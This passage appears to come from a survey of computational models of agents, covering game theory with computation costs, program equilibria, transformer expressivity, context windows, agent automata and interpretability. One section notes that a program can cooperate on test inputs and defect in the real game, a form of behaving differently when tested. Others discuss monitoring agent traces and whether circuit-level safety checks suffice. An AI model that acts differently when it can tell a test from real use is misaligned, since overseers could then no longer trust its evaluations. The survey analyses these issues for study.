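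Deducting points for the machine a player uses can also remove equilibria. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose a player loses 2 points for using a machine that randomises and 1 point for using one that always makes the same move. A player who randomises can then switch to the best single move against the opponent, which scores at least as well on average before the deduction and saves a point. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by changing moves, so there is no equilibrium.

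This argument doesn't require a direct penalty for randomness. Suppose a player is penalized only for steps after the first 10,000. A machine that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities of the form m/2^T, and none of these equals one third. Each player can then exploit the other's slight imbalance.

Halpern and Pass regard this as a useful finding, not a defect of the theory. They prove that equilibria exist under natural conditions, such as when randomising is free. Even without those conditions, players can come close to equilibrium. In the version with 10,000 free steps, they can use coin tosses to randomise almost evenly, leaving the opponent almost nothing to gain.

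A more serious difficulty is that the modeller chooses the penalty for using each strategy. Halpern and Pass show that one can make any computable strategy an equilibrium by setting large enough penalties for all the others. They reply that people stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because switching is a nuisance. That is true, but it does not make the theory testable unless someone independently measures how much people mind switching.

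The theory is more convincing when one plausible penalty on computation explains a puzzling behaviour, such as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. In "tit for tat", a player cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. With the payoffs Halpern and Pass use, defecting only in the last round earns 2 extra points. If each round counts 10% less than the one before, those 2 points are worth about 0.01 after 50 rounds. A player must count the rounds to earn them, so even a tiny penalty for using memory makes tit for tat an equilibrium.

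The model leaves out the effort of finding the best machine, so it suits players with long experience of a game better than players new to it.

### Programs that read each other's code

So far, we have assumed that an agent affects its environment only through its actions, so two programs with the same policy get the same results. If other agents can read the programs, the two can get different results.

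Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs before choosing an action. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to Howard (1988). A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different program.

In a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both cooperate and get 3 points. A player who submits anything else meets a defector and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which is impossible when the players simply choose actions. Tennenholtz proves a similar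 result for all finite games. Programs can sustain in equilibrium any combination of payoffs that independent mixed strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to.

Let A be the program above, and let B be the same program with an added comment. B still compares its opponent's text with the original text of A, so A and B respond in the same way to every opponent and have the same policy. But A cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against B, so the policy alone no longer determines how well an agent does.

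This sensitivity to wording makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such agents would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run their opponents' code instead of comparing texts, so that opponents that act alike get the same treatment. Two programs that simply ran each other would never finish. One solution is for each program to cooperate without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise to simulate its opponent and copy the result. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without simulating further, and every simulation above it copies that choice. An opponent that always defects gets 1 + 3ε points on average, which is less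 than the 3 points it would get by cooperating if ε is below two thirds.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If it simulates each with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the number of simulations grows at every level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* compares this growth to a hydra.

Programs can also look for proofs about each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate when k is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a version, for proofs of limited length, of Löb's theorem, which applies to statements that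 would be true if there were a proof of them. The program can also cooperate with opponents whose code is worded differently from its own. But it defects against an opponent that would cooperate if the opponent's code is so convoluted that every proof of this is longer than k. How the program treats an opponent therefore depends on how hard the opponent's code is to analyse, which is another property that a policy leaves out.

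Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing anything the opponent sees, the equilibria in which no player randomises have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. Black-box testing can leave players in this position, because a program can cooperate on the test inputs for which the opponent sees its answers and defect on all others. Testing prevents this only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real game.

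### Agents inside their environment

In the models above, the theorist or the hardware imposes the agent's limits from outside. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive a limit from the agent's place in the world. They consider environments that can simulate any algorithm and in which every part changes by the same rule, which depends only on nearby parts.

One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built patterns in it that work as general-purpose computers.

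An agent in such a world is a pattern in a finite set of cells. Some cells hold its input, some hold its output, and the rest hold its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the surroundings can influence the internal cells only through the input cells, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory in a partially observed environment. An agent with 1,000 internal cells has at most 2^1000 internal states, so it is a finite-state agent and cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. The environment has infinitely many cells, so it always has more capacity than the agent.

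The proof is short because it assumes that the agent occupies a finite region. It is useful because it shows that the limit does not depend on a number the theorist chooses. However large the designers make the agent, it is still part of a larger world. AIXI, by contrast, is an unlimited agent that stands outside its environment. The argument does not estimate how large a real agent is, so it cannot replace a measured limit on memory or speed for predicting what a particular agent will do.

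Lewandowski and colleagues also ask when a limited agent should keep learning. They propose a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. They prove that an agent pursuing a practical version of this goal does worse if it stops learning. The result depends on the goal and does not follow from being embedded in a larger world, since a robot that only needs to alternate between left and right can stop learning immediately.

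### Memory outside the agent

One can object that a finite-state agent is not limited to its own states if it can write on its surroundings. The part of a Turing machine that reads and writes symbols is itself a finite-state machine. If we call that part the agent and the tape its environment, a finite-state agent can carry out any computation.

With no memory and a deterministic program, the robot with the broken number reader could charge from only six of the twelve cells in its corridor. Suppose each cell has a flag that the robot can see and flip. The robot goes left if the flag is up and right if it is down, and flips the flag each time. It now alternates between the two directions and can charge from every cell, although it still has only one internal state.

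Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of this effect in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. For example, if a reader folds the corner of a page before closing a book, the fold later shows that the page was once unfolded and that the reader stopped there. They prove that any history containing an artifact can be replaced by one that is at least one observation shorter and carries the same information about the next observation.

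Martin and colleagues also trained simple learning agents to find a goal in a 13 by 13 grid, with and without a visible path. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward when it could see the shortest path than an agent with 64 weights and no path. But the experimenters drew the path, and it led to the goal, so it worked at least partly as a signpost, and the comparison does not isolate memory. In a further experiment, the path formed as the agent moved, which is closer to an agent leaving notes for itself. They again found evidence that agents could manage with less capacity. They measured capacity by the number of weights an agent can learn, not by its number of memory states. For these agents, fewer weights meant a smaller field of view.

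The objection is correct, but it does not refute the theorems about finite-state agents. Those theorems describe how an agent responds to a given sequence of observations, and the robot with the flags still responds with one internal state. However, its earlier actions now affect what it observes. An agent's internal states are its only memory if its actions have no effect on its later observations, but if its surroundings keep what it writes, the two have to be analysed together. The extra memory may still be finite. For example, twelve flags have 4,096 possible settings, so the robot and its flags together are a finite-state machine.

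Where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on which parts are likely to stay together. If a robot keeps its notes in a book, we can describe the robot alone as a finite-state agent in an environment that stores information, or the robot and book together as an agent with a tape. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the robot has the book. If someone may move the robot to another building without the book, the first description is more useful because it separates what the robot will still remember from what it will lose.

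### Choosing between the models

| Model | Realism | What one can work out | Dependence on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite states | fits every physical agent, but with a vast number of states | the whole policy, from finitely many tests, if the number of states has a known limit | the minimal machine is unique once the input format is fixed |
| Stack or growing tape | requires unlimited memory | with a stack, whether an action will ever occur; with a tape, often not even that | small changes to the machine rarely matter |
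| Bounded optimality | includes real limits on speed and memory | the best program, for simple families of programs | complete in the strict version, up to a constant factor in the asymptotic one |
| AIXItl | ignores its own enormous running time | an explicit program that nobody could run | depends on the reference machine and the system of proof |
| Charged computation | fits agents that can buy or save computing time | equilibria in particular games, where they exist | depends on costs that the modeller chooses |
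| Embedded automaton | places the agent inside its world | general limits, but few predictions about particular agents | the limit holds in any suitable world, but its size depends on the boundary |

Bounded optimality is the most realistic of these models for a designer who knows the hardware and the task, because it counts a late answer as a failure. But the best program is usually unknown, and the machine's limits are no evidence that whoever built or trained the agent found it.

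Results that hold for many kinds of machine cannot depend on how fast each one runs. The usual kinds of Turing machine can simulate one another, but the simulation may take as many steps as the square of the original number, so a task that takes a million steps on one could take a trillion on another. This slowdown does not change whether running time grows polynomially or exponentially. But predicting whether a robot will choose its move before a door closes requires knowing the robot's actual program and processor.

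## Which computational models fit current AI systems

Most AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are built around a large language model, a neural network that reads a text and predicts its next token. Nearly all such networks are transformers. The machine model that fits such an agent depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. One pass through the network produces a single token. A model that writes out its reasoning may make thousands of passes, each reading the tokens produced by earlier ones. An agent with tools can also keep files and run other programs.

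### One pass through a transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers. At each position, a layer scores every earlier position, averages information from those positions using the scores as weights, and then transforms the result. The numbers at the last position of the final layer determine the next token. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer text adds parallel work but no layers.

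This resembles a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates through which signals flow once from input to output. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) focuses on two circuit classes, AC⁰ and TC⁰. In both, depth stays constant as the input gets longer, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. AC⁰ circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ circuits also have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

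Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, provided the number of digits in the transformer's arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Proofs of this kind replace each part of a layer with a small circuit, using majority gates to average many numbers. The whole circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

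Suppose a conjurer hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. A finite-state agent needs only five states to follow the ball. But probably no transformer can read a list of swaps and name the right cup in a single pass for lists of every length. This is uncertain because the argument assumes that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can. Most complexity theorists believe this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

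It is more accurate to call fixed-depth transformers and finite-state machines incomparable in power, although *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) describes the transformers as less powerful. An attention layer can tell whether a text of any length has more 1s than 0s by averaging +1 for every 1 and −1 for every 0, which no finite-state machine can do. A single pass through a transformer therefore doesn't fit anywhere in the hierarchy from finite-state machines to Turing machines.

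### How far a fixed depth reaches

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, but real inputs are finite. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated the maximum length of text that a given number of layers can handle. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the cups, so a network can process a thousand swaps in ten rounds by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on.

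A transformer with 32 layers can reproduce any finite-state machine's answers on texts of up to 107 tokens. Every four additional layers double that length, so a transformer with 80 layers can handle up to about 440,000 tokens. Making the network wider instead is much less effective, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

These figures show what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training might not find. But in experiments on hard finite-state tasks, the depth at which training succeeded closely matched the theory.

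A designer can also get more depth by running the same layers repeatedly, or more width by adding blank tokens to the input. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer using both can solve every problem that parallel computers solve quickly. Under standard conjectures, a transformer can solve even more problems by writing out intermediate steps.

### Writing out intermediate steps

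A model that writes a chain of thought can follow the ball by writing down its position after every swap. Each pass then needs only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The table includes a tighter limit for the second row, reported by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

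| Steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to n | every finite-state task, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last row holds because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the moves to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step. The text acts as the tape, although the transformer never erases anything.

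Transformers can solve more problems when allowed even slightly more steps. Le and colleagues prove that, for any reasonable limit r(n) of at least n steps and any ε > 0, some problem is solvable in r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in r(n). The usual proof of such a gap constructs a program that disagrees with every program that has a smaller limit. Le and colleagues use a different method because there is no natural way for one transformer to take another as input and run it.

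Transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other with limited overhead, so a classical theorem about Turing machines implies that transformers can solve more problems in n⁹ steps than in n, where n is the length of the input. This larger gap implies that n² steps are also better than n. Suppose they were not, and take any problem that a transformer can solve in n³ steps. If each input is padded with blanks to a length of about n^1.5, then n³ is only the square of the new length, so by assumption some transformer can solve the padded problem in about n^1.5 steps. A transformer given the original input can write the blanks itself and then do the same, so n³ steps would be no better than n². Repeating the argument would eventually make n⁹ no better than n, contradicting the theorem.

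The theorem guarantees that some problem needs the extra steps, but it does not identify a practical one.

### What happens when the window is full

These results assume the text can grow as long as necessary, but a real model can read only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window). Theorists disagree about whether such a model is still Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation.

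Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that transformers with softmax attention, the type that real models use, are Turing-complete if the text they process can grow without limit. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, showed that neither the number of weights nor their precision has to grow, as long as the context window does. For inputs of length n and any s(n) of at least n, transformers of fixed size with a window proportional to s(n) can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with s(n) cells of tape.

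In Li and Wang's proof, the context window works like a queue, where each new token joins at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. The queue holds the machine's tape, which the transformer copies forward symbol by symbol, making changes as it goes. The window therefore only needs to be as long as the tape, however long the computation takes. The simulation is slower than the original machine, because t steps of a machine with s cells can take about t × s tokens.

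Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that a model whose context window grows with the input is a family of different models. A deployed system has one network with a fixed context window, and separate software decides what goes into the window when the text no longer fits. They show that this software largely determines what the system can compute.

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex can replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. Everything such a system remembers has to fit in the model's context window, so it is a finite-state agent. If the software instead keeps the whole text in a queue, shows the model the front of the queue and adds each new token to the back, the system's memory is equivalent to a tape the length of its input. If the model can run Python programs with unlimited storage, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of which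 network it contains.

The disagreement is about what to hold fixed, not about the mathematics. People call a laptop a universal computer although its disk is finite, because they can buy a larger disk without changing the processor. Li and Wang's theorem justifies calling a transformer universal in the same sense if its owner can extend its context window. Cui and colleagues' description is a better guide to what a particular product will do today.

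### Why "finite-state" is not enough

A language model is a finite-state machine, as any physical computer is, but this fact is almost useless because the model has so many states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 256,000 tokens, the window has 10^1,280,000 possible contents. Testing can identify a machine with a known number of states, but the tests for a machine this large could never finish.

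A more specific assumption is more informative. If a model's weights are fixed and it receives only the last 256,000 tokens, it must give the same next-token probabilities after any two histories that end in the same 256,000 tokens. The memoryless circuit in the corridor had to treat cells 1 and 9 alike for the same reason. An older event can affect the model only if the window still contains a trace of it. The weights and the contents of the window therefore determine the next token's probabilities. This holds only for the model itself, because an agent that can search its old files may bring back information that left the window long ago.

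### Agents sorted by their memory

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, revised in 2026, model the agent as a whole. They assume that the language model makes random choices among the actions the surrounding software permits, and they classify the software by the memory it keeps between steps. If that memory has a fixed limit, the possible sequences of observations and actions are those of a finite-state machine. If it is a stack, they are those of a pushdown automaton, and if it is an unlimited store that the agent can reread at will, they can be those of any Turing machine.

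| Design | Condition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based workflow | fixed flowchart, no growing store | finite-state |
| Manager that delegates to workers | each task returns to the one that called it, with no other store | stack |
| Loop of reasoning and tool calls | rereads only a fixed window of history | finite-state |
| Loop of reasoning and tool calls | can reread unlimited notes | Turing machine |

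One example is an agent that has to book a flight to London for under $500. A finite-state version has slots for the destination, the date, the budget and whether the user has confirmed. If it distinguishes 50 destinations, 365 dates, 20 price bands and whether or not the user has confirmed, it has 730,000 states, which is few enough for standard software to calculate the probability that it books a flight without confirmation. A version with a stack can set the booking aside, check the user's calendar and return to where it was. A version that keeps unlimited notes can do open-ended research, but no general method can decide whether such an agent will ever book without confirmation, so its developers have to limit its steps or analyse a simplified version.

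Koohestani and colleagues therefore recommend the weakest class that can perform the task. They also warn that finite-state agents sharing an unlimited store can together be as powerful as a Turing machine.

The classification is theoretical, without measurements, and it depends on counting all of the agent's memory. If the booking agent's language model can also read the entire conversation, the four slots are only part of its state, and two conversations that fill the slots identically may lead to different actions. The theorems concern only which sequences are possible, so to calculate how likely an unsafe action is, an engineer also needs the language model's probabilities, which may change with the wording of a request.

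### Machines recovered from agents' traces

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, worked in the opposite direction and built machines from records of what agents had done. They used twelve public collections of runs, in which agents fixed software, browsed the web, operated desktop computers or served customers. The method has four steps:

1. Replace each message in a run with a symbol for the kind of activity, such as "search" or "edit".
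2. Arrange all the runs in a tree that branches wherever they differ.
3. Merge all the points in the tree that follow the same activity.
4. Drop most of the transitions that occurred only once.

In the run "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, so the machine has a loop from search to edit and back.

The resulting machines have between 7 and 43 states. When Cho and colleagues replayed held-out runs, the machines followed at least 99.7% of the steps on average, and they rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps had been shuffled.

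However, the third step always produces one state for each activity plus a starting state, so the small number of states is not a discovery about the agents. The 42 activities in one customer-service collection had to give 43 states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), an earlier web version, equates the merging with the Myhill–Nerode theorem, but that theorem merges histories only if they have the same possible continuations, which may well differ between two runs that have both just reached "search".

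Cho and colleagues measured, in bits, how uncertain a predictor is about the next activity. Across five collections, the uncertainty was 2.44 bits for a predictor that used only how common each activity was, and 0.93 bits for the state machine. The machine did no better than a table of which activity tends to follow which, because it is essentially such a table. A predictor that also used the last seven activities reached 0.73 bits, so the agents' behaviour depends on more of the history than the machine's states record.

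The machines are still useful for monitoring. On one customer-service collection, a classifier that used features of the replayed runs gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Early warning was harder, and the figure was 66% a quarter of the way through runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. A simple alarm for the same agent scored 0.904 on a common measure of accuracy. This was slightly worse than flagging every run, which scored 0.914 because 84% of the runs failed.

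These machines describe an agent's behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. Cho and colleagues say that nobody can identify the machine that generated a set of runs from the runs alone. They also built one machine from the runs of four language models, and it could follow all four perfectly. Machines built separately for each model shared 80 to 92% of their transitions. Cho and colleagues conclude that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts shape its pattern of behaviour more than its language model does, at least in the customer-service tests where they compared models.

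In other agents, a finite-state machine is part of the mechanism. *DART* (2026) studies agents whose software explicitly lists states and permits only certain transitions between them. An engineer can change what such an agent may do by deleting a transition, whereas deleting one from a recovered machine changes only the description. But these agents also keep a separate working memory, so the listed states do not determine what the language model will choose.

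### Evidence from inside networks

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a network's training objective reveals little about how the network achieves it. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks for parts that function as a world model or a planner.

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with a few hidden states. An ideal predictor of such a sequence keeps a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state based on the tokens so far. With three hidden states, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes the possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map turned the network's activations into the same fractal, although the network was trained only to predict the next token. The activations therefore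 contained the ideal predictor's belief states, but this does not by itself prove that later layers use them.

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues tested whether a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, without being given a model of the game, used predictions to choose its actions. They could read from its activations, square by square, where it was going to move and push boxes. By altering those activations, they could steer it along a different route. Later that year, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of a similar network and found some that encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. This kind of evidence shows a program using a prediction to choose its actions, which its policy alone cannot show.

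Other networks perform well without a coherent model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks' next turns were almost always legal, but the networks often failed a test based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The test checks whether routes to the same junction, with the same destination, allow the same continuations, and whether routes to different junctions allow different ones. The street map that best fitted the networks' outputs had impossible streets, and their performance fell when they had to take detours. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported a similar gap in a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well. When they adapted it to predict forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

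These networks are all small and work in closed worlds, so the results don't settle what a large language model contains. Together, the results make it unsafe to infer from good performance that a network has a world model or that it lacks one.

### The shallow-circuits argument

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tries to explain what its author sees as "capable behavior without apparent agent structure" in large language models. The author would have expected systems this capable to pursue their goals ruthlessly. The post proposes that a language model stores a vast number of small circuits, each shallow enough to run in one pass through the network. The circuits overlap in the network's units, so there can be more circuits than units. On each pass, the network selects circuits that suit the text so far.

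A table of circuits differs from the lookup table in the old philosophical objection, which would be far too large for any network to store. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that findings from inside networks make it increasingly untenable to describe them as tables of inputs and outputs, but a table of circuits could be consistent with those findings. It could also fit within Altair's proposed limit on program length, because the circuits are far shorter than a list of all their answers.

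The paper concludes that the network's choice of circuits must also be a shallow computation. This would explain why models often try one strategy after another instead of learning in detail from a failure, and why their misbehaviour tends to look opportunistic and not part of a larger plan. The paper also speculates that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them.

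The depth limit on a single pass is sound, but the argument is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning. The author suggests that each token passes on only about ten bits, too few for a general search. One reader replied that later passes can also read the internal activations of earlier ones, which carry far more. But activations can pass information only from earlier layers to later ones, so this route runs out of layers after about a hundred steps. Only the written tokens can carry a computation further, but a model can write many of them. A chain of 10,000 tokens at ten bits each holds 100,000 bits, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem a polynomial number of steps is enough for any polynomial-time search. The author concedes that long chains of thought may make the argument moot.

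*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a separate claim about behaviour, that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. The theory predicts that a task's rarity matters more for models than for people, so a small change to the rules of chess should hurt a model's play more than a person's. Testing this requires a measure of similarity that does not depend on whether the model succeeded. Even if the prediction held, it would not show how the model works, since a network that plans could also fail on unfamiliar tasks.

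Other readers of the LessWrong post objected to its conclusions about safety. One asked what it could mean for a circuit that adds numbers to be aligned. Another pointed out that simple circuits can combine into almost any program, just as logic gates do, so alignment achieved circuit by circuit might not extend to unfamiliar situations. The second objection is strong because a thousand circuits can form 10^30 different sequences of ten, and a developer could check every circuit individually without testing more than a tiny fraction of those sequences.
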